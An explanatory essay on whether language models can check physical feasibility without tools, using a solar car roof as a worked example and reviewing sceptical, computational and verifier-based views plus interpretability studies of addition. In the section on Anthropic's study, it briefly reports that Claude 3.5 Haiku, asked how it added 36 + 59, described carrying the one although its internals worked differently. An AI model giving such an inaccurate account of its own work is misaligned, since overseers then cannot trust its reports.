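# Can language models judge physical feasibility without external tools?

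## What a feasibility check involves, and what counts as working without tools

A large language model is a neural network whose basic training is in predicting text. Chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them whether things are physically possible, such as a machine in an advertisement, an experiment in a grant proposal, or a plan for heating a house. Answering usually takes at least a short calculation. Because the model was trained to predict text, the number in its reply may come from a calculation or may only resemble the numbers that tend to appear in such replies. Many assistants can now also run code or search the web, in which case part of the work happens outside the model.

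A language model reads and produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In next-token training, the network processes enormous amounts of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers of recent models add further training, including practice on problems whose answers a program can check, but the finished model still produces one token at a time. A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to its prediction of the next token. The network has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence.

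Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a model work through intermediate steps in writing before it answers. Each new token is added to the input, so later passes can use it. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, explain that models built for reasoning usually fill a separate block of "think tokens" before giving a final answer.

A tool is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a code interpreter, a calculator, a simulator or a search engine. The model writes a request, perhaps a few lines of Python. Another program runs the request and adds the output to the model's input before the model continues. Retrieval means fetching documents or data from outside the model and placing them in its input. A search tool does this, and a user who pastes in a data sheet has the same effect.

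### Five steps, worked on a solar roof

One example of a feasibility claim is that solar panels on a car's roof can refill a 75 kWh battery in a day. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. The battery size is realistic. In *Potential and Challenges of Vehicle Integrated Photovoltaics for Passenger Cars*, Heinrich, Kutter and colleagues (2020) compared ten electric cars, including a Tesla Model 3 with a 75 kWh battery, and took 2 square metres as a typical roof area. Checking the claim takes five steps.

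1. Find the limiting quantity. Here it is energy, namely the sunlight that falls on the roof in a day. Price, weight and wiring only matter if there is enough of that.
2. Recall the facts. The roof measures 2 square metres, full sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre at ground level, and a sunny day brings roughly as much light as 5 hours of full sun.
3. Set up the relation. Energy equals area times intensity times time times the efficiency of the panels. For a ceiling, set the efficiency to 100%.
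4. Do the arithmetic. 2 × 1,000 × 5 = 10,000 watt-hours, or 10 kWh.
5. Compare with the claim and its margin. The battery needs 75 kWh and the roof can collect at most 10, so the claim fails by a factor of 7.5.

An error at any step can make the verdict wrong, and the errors can be of different kinds. Someone who takes the battery's charging speed as the limiting quantity may do the arithmetic correctly but solve the wrong problem. Another kind of error is to relate correct facts in the wrong way, for example by confusing kilowatts with kilowatt-hours.

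The margin shows how wrong the inputs could be without changing the verdict. The least certain input above is the 5 hours, since midsummer days bring more. But even if the noon sun shone on the roof for all 24 hours, the ceiling would rise only to 48 kWh, well short of 75. Counting the Model 3's large rear window, as Heinrich and colleagues do, brings the area to 2.5 square metres and the 24-hour figure to 60 kWh, so the claim fails in any weather.

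The 10 kWh figure is an upper bound, meaning that the true value cannot exceed it if the stated assumptions hold. Upper bounds are easy to calculate because the details that complicate an exact estimate (dust, heat, the angle of the sun, losses in the cables) all lower the true figure, so the person checking can ignore them. However, a bound can only be used to refute a claim, not to confirm it, since a claim that falls below the bound may still be false.

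Supporting a claim requires an estimate, which is a best guess at the actual value. Real panels convert about 22% of the light at best, so the roof yields about 2.2 kWh on that sunny day. At 0.17 kWh per kilometre, this is enough to drive about 13 km. A 10 km commute needs 1.7 kWh, so the claim that the roof can power it passes by a factor of 1.3.

That margin is thin enough for the details to matter. Heinrich and colleagues assume a panel efficiency of 20% and then take off another 12% for soiling, temperature and cabling. These figures reduce the yield to 1.76 kWh, enough for just over 10 km. An earlier edition of *Solar Power On-board*, a flyer from Fraunhofer ISE, the German solar research institute where Heinrich's group works, gives almost the same range, up to 10 km on a sunny summer day in open country in southern Germany.

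The roof supplies less energy on an average day than on a sunny one. Heinrich and colleagues calculate that an unshaded 2-square-metre roof in Freiburg collects about 450 kWh a year, or 1.2 kWh a day, which is enough for about 7 km. The figure falls to 266 kWh a year if the car is parked underground at night and on weekends and gets sun only during office hours. The 2026 edition of Fraunhofer ISE's *Solar Power On-board* gives a lower estimate of up to 1,300 km a year from a 300-watt roof in southern Germany, or about 3.6 km a day. Fraunhofer ISE's *Real-world data confirms potential of vehicle-integrated solar panels* reports nine months of road measurements across Europe, which confirm that panels on vehicles are useful but also show that shading and user behaviour are serious obstacles. The commute claim is therefore true for a sunny day but not for an average one. An answer of "yes, about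 13 km" that doesn't mention the weather would be arithmetically correct but misleading.

The 13 km figure is a small example of a Fermi estimate, an order-of-magnitude answer found by multiplying a few roughly known quantities. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected a thousand such questions from quizzes and olympiads (how far would the sea rise if all the world's ice melted?) and found that the language models of the day were off by two orders of magnitude on average. Those models are long obsolete, but their errors show why the size of the margin matters. An error of a factor of 100 could reverse the verdict on the battery claim, which fails by a factor of 7.5. An error of a factor of two could not, but it could reverse the verdict on the commute. Errors in the separate factors can also multiply, so a long chain of guesses needs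 a wider margin than a short one.

### Three ways for a claim to fail

A claim can break a physical law, exceed present technology, or conflict with measurements. For *SFBench*, a set of 197 materials-science claims, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) encouraged their specialists to consider similar grounds: theoretical limits, technological limits and empirical evidence. The solar roof can fail on any of these grounds, depending on what its maker promises.

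The promise of a full battery breaks a physical law, because a panel can't give out more energy than it receives as light. A promise of 30 km a day would take 5.1 kWh, which is under the 10 kWh ceiling but requires panels that convert 51% of the light. Heinrich and colleagues expect 30% from the next generation of cells, which stack two light-absorbing materials, so this promise is beyond current technology. Verdicts of this kind go out of date, so Costello and colleagues want every feasibility score to be dated. A promise of 10 km a day, averaged over the year in Freiburg with an ordinary 20% efficient solar roof, fails for a third reason, which is that the city gets too little sun, according to ten years of irradiation records.

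The three kinds of failure differ in which steps are hardest for a language model. Recognizing a breach of energy conservation takes a standard textbook principle, a few common facts and some multiplication, so most of the difficulty is in steps 3 and 4. For a conflict with measurements, almost all the difficulty is in step 2. For example, one of Costello and colleagues' sample claims is that a little gallium makes an iron alloy tougher. Gallium makes the alloy brittle, because liquid gallium spreads along the boundaries between the metal's grains. Someone who had never read about this effect would be unlikely to derive it, and a model that did not learn it in training has to look it up or judge the claim without it.

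Supporting a claim also takes more than rejecting it, because one sound objection is enough to reject it, while support has to cover every point on which the claim depends. Costello and colleagues had their experts grade explanations by that rule. A model could therefore be decent at spotting claims that violate physical limits or conservation laws and still be a poor judge of whether a plausible plan would work.

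### Four test conditions

Reports that a model "can" or "cannot" do physics often omit what resources it had. Four conditions are easy to confuse, but they differ in which steps of the check happen outside the model.

| Condition | What the model has | Source of the facts (step 2) | Place of the arithmetic (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | The question | Trained weights | Inside the network, before or while it produces the answer |
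| Written reasoning only | The question and its own written steps | Trained weights | The network, with written steps as scratch paper |
| Local code without internet | The same, plus a code interpreter | Trained weights, plus any constants stored in the software | The interpreter, if the model calls it |
| Code with search | The same, plus web search | Trained weights or the web | The interpreter, if the model calls it |

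Strictly, only the first two rows count as "without tools". In the first three rows, the model does step 1, choosing the limiting quantity, itself. It also does so in the fourth, unless a search finds someone else's analysis.

Tests of a model's immediate answer require the number before any explanation. In one experiment in *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked for a single whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its first token. (Their answer key needs some care. It puts the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania at 10¹³, but dividing the state's 119,000 square kilometres by the area of a penny gives about 4 × 10¹⁴.) The Fermi prompts in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) ask for the answer and a confidence first and the reasoning afterwards, so the written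 reasoning cannot influence the number. This format does not guarantee an immediate answer, though, because a model that fills a block of think tokens before its visible reply has already had room to work out the answer.

When people ask whether a model can work something out "by itself", most have in mind the condition that allows written reasoning only, which can run from two lines to many pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of a 2026 model, mentions that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, so the line between the first condition and the second may be shifting as models improve.

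The third condition is an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes a container with Python, the usual scientific libraries and no internet access. Claude decides whether running code would help, and it answers directly when a question needs only simple arithmetic, simple unit conversions or well-known mathematical facts. By that description, Claude would probably do the solar-roof sum without running code. A score from a test that allowed code may therefore include many answers that the model produced unaided, and readers can identify those only from the record of tool calls.

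A model that can search may find the answer instead of working it out, so testers who care about the difference have to check for this. Anthropic did so when it ran its Claude Mythos Preview with tools on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. It blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had a second model review the transcripts for looked-up answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. The model scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% with reasoning only.

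The same model can score very differently on the same questions depending on which tools it has. Zhu and colleagues tested models on CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished research problems in physics. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, solved 5.7% with written reasoning only, around 10% with code, and 12.6% with code and search. Someone who quoted its score without saying which tools it had could therefore be off by a factor of two. Those scores date from 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 35.7%.

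Developers do not always say whether a model had access to tools during a test. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI labels one test "w/ tools" and another "no tools" but leaves most of the others unlabeled. It also notes that the tools in its tests may differ from those in the ChatGPT that customers use. DeepSeek reports that a version of its V4 Pro model scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a much larger gap than Anthropic's. According to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, DeepSeek does not specify which tools the model used.

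A reader cannot tell from an answer's appearance whether the model had access to tools. Costello and colleagues ran their baseline models without web search but prompted them to support each explanation with hyperlinks, so any links in those answers came from the models' weights.

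## Three views on whether predicting text rules out calculating

Suppose someone asks a model how much energy a car's solar roof can collect on a sunny day, and it answers "at most 10 kWh". The answer is right, but people disagree about how the model produced it. The sceptical view is that a text predictor produces plausible numbers without calculating them, and 10 kWh is just the sort of figure that appears in such replies. The computational view is that predicting text well involves real calculation, especially when the model can write out its steps. People who hold the external-check view care less about what happens inside the network, and think that models can propose good estimates but something outside the model must check them.

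### The sceptical view

Next-token training rewards a model for matching its training text, whether the next token there was a measured value, a guess or a misprint. It doesn't check whether the text is true. A model could therefore learn that replies about solar roofs contain a figure in kilowatt-hours, and roughly how large that figure tends to be, without learning how to calculate it.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form and what the speaker wants to convey, which lies outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation, however much text it gets.

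Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the line and poses as one of the castaways. It manages small talk well. But when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something that followed similar messages in the past, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. The catapult message is close to being a feasibility question, and the octopus's reply is what sceptics fear from a language model, because it sounds encouraging but isn't based on any assessment of whether the catapult would work.

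Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four contained a number (seven, six, ten and five), but none contained eight. They argued that no pure language model, meaning a system trained only to predict strings, could solve the problem.

Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems trained only on linguistic form. They allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that go beyond form, and they discussed unit tests, in which programmers record what a program should output for a given input. Recent models also practice on problems with checkable answers, which arguably puts them outside the original argument.

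Calculating also probably does not require meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, since a pocket calculator adds correctly without representing what anyone wants to convey. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the standard positions partly by whether they credit models with referential semantics, which ties words to things, or inferential semantics, which ties expressions to one another. Knowing that a kilowatt is a thousand watts is mostly inferential. The blog post *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) grants that the octopus argument has a lot of validity, but argues that much meaning arises from relations between words, as when "payment" helps to explain "postage stamp". If so, the octopus argument gives more reason to doubt that a model can choose the limiting quantity and recall the facts than to doubt that it can do the multiplication.

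Sceptics can make a more testable claim by using a model's training objective to predict its errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Embers of Autoregression*, using a method from biology, where researchers predict an animal's abilities from the problem it evolved to solve. For example, birds that store thousands of seeds have better spatial memory than relatives that store few. Because language models are trained to predict internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. They expected unlikely inputs to have a weaker effect.

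The expectation that models favor common answers follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), where P(input | output) measures how well the output fits the input and P(output) is how common the output is in general text. When a model counts letters, only one output fits, so its frequency should make no difference. But a network estimates the fit imperfectly, so several outputs remain plausible and the more common ones have an advantage.

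In an invented example, a model's reading of a word favours 29 letters over 30 by odds of 3 to 2, but 30 is three times as common as 29 in text. The combined odds are 3 × 1 to 2 × 3, or 3 to 6, so the model answers 30. If its reading favoured 29 by 9 to 1, the combined odds would be 9 to 3 and it would correctly answer 29. How common a number is in text therefore affects the answer less as the model's calculation improves.

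GPT-4 behaved much like this in 2023. It answered 30 both when the correct count was 30 and when it was 29. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden sentence was likely text and 13% when it was unlikely. McCoy and colleagues say they are claiming only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models are incapable of them.

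### The computational view

The usual reply to the sceptic is that a training objective doesn't determine how a model meets it. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem is thinking about neither. In the same way, next-token training favours whatever machinery predicts tokens well, and for the token after "three plus three is" that might be a mechanism for addition. Alexander cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network does something like measurement to make this prediction. It tracks the number of characters along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares lengths by rotating those curves.

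Calculations that no one has written down before are a clearer test of whether a model calculates or recalls. For example, at 640 watts per square metre, a 3.7-square-metre solar car roof collects 7,814 watt-hours in 3.3 hours. Very probably no document contains that multiplication, so a model that answers 7,814 must have combined the three inputs rather than memorized the result. Rounder answers are harder to interpret, and most answers to feasibility questions are round. "About 8 kWh" could come from a multiplication or from a vague sense that car roofs collect a little under 10 kWh.

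Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, goes further and argues that training to predict text rewards abilities the text's writers did not need. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, but predicting the list requires factoring the product. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper well would take some grasp of the experiment.

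Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models will not factor large numbers. His argument is limited because training can reward an ability without producing it. A commenter on the post noted that the lowest possible loss is a poor predictor of the loss a particular system will reach.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test, called a distinguisher, can tell a stretch of a model's output from a stretch of real text, then the model's next-token loss can still be reduced. This loss is the penalty for giving low probability to the tokens that actually came next. Checking a sum is an easy test of this kind. So if the sums in real documents are mostly right and a model's are mostly wrong, the model can still become a better predictor, and learning to add is one way to do it. But the test compares the model's output with real text, which may be false. If most web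 pages about a fuel-saving magnet said that it worked, a perfect predictor of web pages would reproduce that claim.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that language models do more than predict tokens. Their first argument is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers redesigned it for play. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the philosophers found little evidence that the company ever reworked it for that purpose, so they still class it as a water displacer. They liken language models to Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. They also argue that calling a model a token predictor explains too little. If one model knows baseball and another knows baking, both predict tokens, so that description cannot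 explain why only one can tell you how to whisk an egg.

Their paper makes a good case that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description, but it does not show that any model calculates, since a system could encode rich associations among words and still be unable to multiply.

Training after the text-prediction stage matters more for this question. In her 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper asked the untuned GPT-2 who was president in 1880, and it continued her sentence with invented history. She writes that today's assistants answer the question because of this later training. One reader objected that it only shifts the probabilities, so the finished model is still a next-token predictor. That is true of the output, but when the training consists of problems with checked answers, the reward depends on whether the number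 is correct, so the sceptic's premise that training depends only on text no longer holds.

### Does "it predicts text" imply "it does not calculate"?

Predicting text does not logically rule out calculating, because "predicting text" describes what a program outputs, not how it produces that output. For example, a program that continues arithmetic worksheets could read "3.7 × 640 × 3.3 =", run an ordinary multiplication routine, and assign nearly all the probability to the correct digits. It would be a next-token predictor that calculates.

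It also doesn't follow that a model must calculate because calculating would lower its loss. GPT-2 was trained on next-token prediction too, and it could not add three and five. Since this objective is compatible with both outcomes, we can't tell from it alone whether a given model calculates.

The sceptical premise is more useful as a prediction of where errors will occur, and that prediction has been fairly accurate. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1, the first OpenAI model trained specifically to reason in writing. It was far better than its predecessors on rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most likely sentences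 to 47% for the least likely, and it used more tokens on unlikely answers in all four tasks where the researchers varied how likely the answer was. They concluded that training for reasoning can reduce the sensitivity to probability but might not remove it.

Some of the original failures have since disappeared. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test on six models, which got 80.3% of the answers right with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The test had only five items, but it illustrates a general difficulty. The prediction is about how errors are distributed, so it can't be tested on a task where a model makes none. Researchers then need harder tasks. McCoy and colleagues, for example, had o1 sort words that all began with the same letter.

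Even where the predicted pattern appears, it is weaker evidence for the sceptical view than it may seem. The unlikely sentences in the 2023 cipher test were scrambled strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 13% of them, though nobody could guess such a sentence from plausibility alone. On the Bayesian account, the model must also extract some information from the input, since otherwise it would always give the most common answer. The results fit a noisy calculation that favours familiar answers when the result is uncertain.

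Someone asking about a machine has more reason to doubt the model's answer when the numbers or conditions are unusual. GPT-4's answer to the 7/5 problem was 7% too low, and an error like that would matter only for a claim with a thin margin.

### The external-check view

One can accept that models calculate and still refuse to rely on an unchecked answer. The main advocate of outside checks is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues treat proposing a plan and verifying it as different abilities. In their framework, the model reads a problem and writes a candidate plan. Outside critics test the plan and send any objections back to the model, which tries again. If the critics never pass a wrong plan, every plan the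 framework outputs is correct.

Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Having it criticise its own answers made its results worse, because it passed over correct colourings it had already found and ended up with wrong ones.

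An outside checker can pick out a correct plan from many attempts. In the group's planning tests, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were correct. If every attempt at a problem had an independent 12% chance of success, 20 attempts would include at least one correct plan with probability 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92%, and a sound checker would find it. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. A checker would also help with a much better model. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that o1-preview solved 587 of 600 problems (97.8%) in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, but a user who has only the plans does not know which 13 are wrong.

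The external-check view is about guarantees, so high accuracy does not refute it. Its proponents welcome better models. The 2025 paper describes reasoning models as "better generators", and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which tested o1 with a sound verifier, found signs that such models also gain more from the verifier's feedback than older ones did. Needing a check does not imply that a model cannot calculate, since engineers who can calculate still have colleagues check their work.

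The 2024 paper also made a stronger claim, that language models cannot plan by themselves, partly because a network takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. This seemed to rule out principled reasoning. Written reasoning weakens the argument, because a harder question can get more tokens, though the paper answered that adding written steps changes the question. The Blocksworld score also counts against the claim, although Kambhampati and colleagues add that the models of early 2025 still failed on larger problems. When they disguised the names of the blocks and moves, o1-preview's score fell to 52.8%.

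Their results on unsolvable problems matter most for feasibility, because asking whether a machine can work is asking whether a problem has a solution. Given a puzzle with no solution, these models confidently produced an impossible plan and often an elaborate justification for it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* likewise found that o1 offered incoherent plans for most of the unsolvable cases. A high score on solvable problems may therefore be weak evidence that a model can judge feasibility. The models tested in both papers are now old, and newer ones may do better.

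Physical claims also lack the kind of checker that Blocksworld has. The rules of Blocksworld fit on a page, and a program can test any plan against them. For the solar roof, a calculator can guarantee that the multiplication is correct, and a unit checker could catch mismatched units, but no program can guarantee that the roof measures 2 square metres or that sunlight is the right quantity to consider.

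*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes this problem in general terms and reports a verifier that passed all 42 of its own test cases but failed in use because the model under test gave it the wrong subproblems. Even Lean, a program that rigorously checks mathematical proofs, checks only the statement it receives, which a model may have written.

An outside check can also be less reliable than the model. To test AI models, the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, along with the physicists' own solutions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have solved nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it found subtle errors in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. The physicists'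 solutions were therefore not a sound external check in Kambhampati's sense.

### Who has changed position

Since 2023, people on all sides have revised what they say models can do. They have moved much less on how models do it.

Sébastien Bubeck's statements show the clearest shift. In 2023 he was the lead author of a paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a section of that paper also traced failures in arithmetic to predicting only the next word. Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the model behind one of the company's mathematical proofs "is reasoning like a human would". The models changed a great deal in those three years, so the two statements need not conflict.

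Kambhampati now has a higher opinion of how well the models perform. When Quanta Magazine asked him about the same proof, he said "we are in wondrous times". But he still thinks that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, training against a verifier gradually builds the results of checking into the model's guesses. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, another prominent critic, agrees that written reasoning improves accuracy. She worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons, which would make it hard to trust when nobody can verify the answer.

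Other sceptics have conceded less. Bender was still presenting the octopus argument in 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called a new paper from Apple "pretty devastating" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), though he also saw a weakness in it. The paper reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles. Bubeck calls those results wrong and blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

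More test scores may not settle the dispute. In a survey of the philosophical debate, Millière and a co-author (2026) trace it to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Two people can agree on every score in this section and still disagree about whether to call the process reasoning. They can make more progress on narrower questions, such as whether a model gets unfamiliar sums right and whether changing a written step changes the answer.

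### Five disputed questions

The three views disagree on five questions that evidence can address. Few of the people quoted above have written about all five, so some entries in the table show what a view implies rather than what its supporters have said.

| Question | Sceptical view | Computational view | External-check view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network calculate before it writes anything? | No. Immediate answers will be good for common numbers and drift towards familiar values for rare ones. | Yes, within limits. Unseen sums will often come out right, and researchers will find the parts of the network that do the work. | It may, but a correct answer carries no guarantee. |
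| Do written steps amount to calculation? | No. They imitate worked solutions and will break down on problems longer than those in training. | Yes. The steps hold intermediate results, so changing one should change the answer. | They produce better proposals, which still need checking. |
| Does skill at physics problems carry over to judging feasibility? | Poorly, because exam problems have familiar forms and real proposals often do not. | Largely, because both draw on the same facts and relations. | Not reliably. Models may defend impossible plans. |
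| What do code and retrieval add? | Most of the reliability, since they replace guessed numbers. | Precision on long sums, and facts that the model lacks. | A guarantee for the steps that a sound tool checks, and for no others. |
| Do written reasoning and stated confidence show how an estimate was made? | No. Both are further plausible text. | Often, when the answer depends on the steps. | Not well enough to replace a check of the estimate itself. |

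## Whether the network calculates before it writes anything

When a model answers immediately, it shows no written steps, so researchers who want to know where the number came from have to look inside the network or ask questions that would expose a guess. Most who looked inside studied addition, because it is simple enough to trace from start to finish. Feasibility checks mostly need multiplication, so the addition studies are better evidence on whether a network can calculate at all than on how well it would calculate in a real check.

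### What happens inside a model during addition

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and every layer of the network updates that list. Researchers can take the list after any layer and work out which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* with GPT-2-XL, a large version of GPT-2, which they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. The trained model got 99.74% of the test sums right.

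The model approached the right answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30 of its 48 layers, its answer was rarely exact but often within 10. If the model were retrieving memorized sums, the right answer should appear abruptly at some layer.

Zhou and colleagues found that the model narrows down the answer with waves. Each wave raises the scores of some candidate answers and lowers those of others, in a pattern that repeats along the number line. A wave with a period of 2 can favour even numbers, and one with a period of 10 can favour numbers that end in 8. These high-frequency waves pick out numbers with a particular remainder, whatever their size. Low-frequency waves give the answer's approximate size. One with a period of 520 has a single broad peak, so it can favour numbers around 108 but can hardly separate 108 from 109.

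For 15 + 93, the slow waves favoured numbers near 108, layer 33 favoured even numbers, and layer 45 favoured numbers with the right last digit. The five strongest waves together were enough to give 108. The size estimate can be as rough as 99 to 117, because the nearest other numbers that end in 8 are 98 and 118.

The fast waves came from text prediction. When the researchers trained the same network on addition from scratch, it used only slow waves and made more mistakes. When they repeated the training with number representations from a text-trained model, it got every test sum right. Evidently, the model had learned more about numbers from predicting text than which ones look plausible.

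GPT-2-XL had extra training on addition, so it might not be typical. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three general language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, they scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

In all three, the representation of a number a contains a itself, as a position along a line, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. A point that circles while it moves along a line traces a helix, so the researchers call this a helix representation.

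To add two numbers, the network can then add their angles. For 36 + 59, the dial with period 10 has 36 at 216° (six tenths of a turn) and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the dial with period 100, the two numbers sit at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that dial, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the dial with period 10, which makes the last digit much easier to get right.

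Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this through GPT-J's 28 layers. Parts of layers 9 to 14 copy both numbers' dials to the end of the sum. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into dials for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 turn those into a score for each candidate answer.

A pattern inside a network may be a by-product that plays no part in the answer, so the researchers also tested whether changing this one affected the answer. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then overwrote its representation of that number with the dial settings for the right one. The score of the right answer rose by 7.21, close to the 8.34 they got by copying in the model's own representation of the right number. For multiplication by 1.5, the dials recovered less of the effect (5.16 out of 7.86), so they probably capture only part of what the model uses to multiply.

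Anthropic's researchers found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described it in 2025 on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced 36 + 59 along two paths that run side by side. One path deals in rough values. It combines something near 36 with something near 60 and arrives at a total near 92. The other path deals only in last digits and uses a memorized table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer. (When the researchers asked the model how it got there, it described carrying the one instead.)

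The table entry for 6 and 9 also appeared in text without a plus sign. In one case, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The swap should have made no difference if the model had memorized the citation.

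### An algorithm or many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models have no general method for arithmetic. They examined single neurons, the units that make up a layer, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) accounted for most of its correct answers, and 91% of these neurons followed a rule the researchers could identify. One neuron, for example, became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several unrelated rules like this each raised the score of 158 a little, until it had the highest score. The researchers call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

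An algorithm and a large set of rules can be hard to tell apart, because both can give the right answer to a sum the model has never seen, but they should fail differently.

| | Memorized answers | Many narrow rules | One algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sums | Wrong | Right where enough rules apply | Right |
| Effect of disabling a few important neurons | A few particular sums fail | The sums that those rules cover suffer most | Nearly all sums suffer |
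| Errors | On sums missing from the training text | Scattered, where rules misfire or push too weakly | Few, and with a common cause |
| Longer numbers | Wrong | Wrong unless the model has learned rules for them | Right, given enough steps |

Nikankin and colleagues' tests mostly fit the middle column. When they disabled all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. The errors also fit, because the rules supported the correct answer more weakly in the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than in those it got right, even though more rules supported it on average. Plain memorization fits badly, because the researchers explained most of the model's performance on the roughly 500,000 additions with a total of 1,000 or less using 3,200 neurons.

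You can generalize more safely from one correct answer if the network uses an algorithm than if it uses a set of rules. An algorithm that gets 226 − 68 right will also get 228 − 68 right, but a set of rules might not, because a rule for even numbers that fires on 226 may miss 228.

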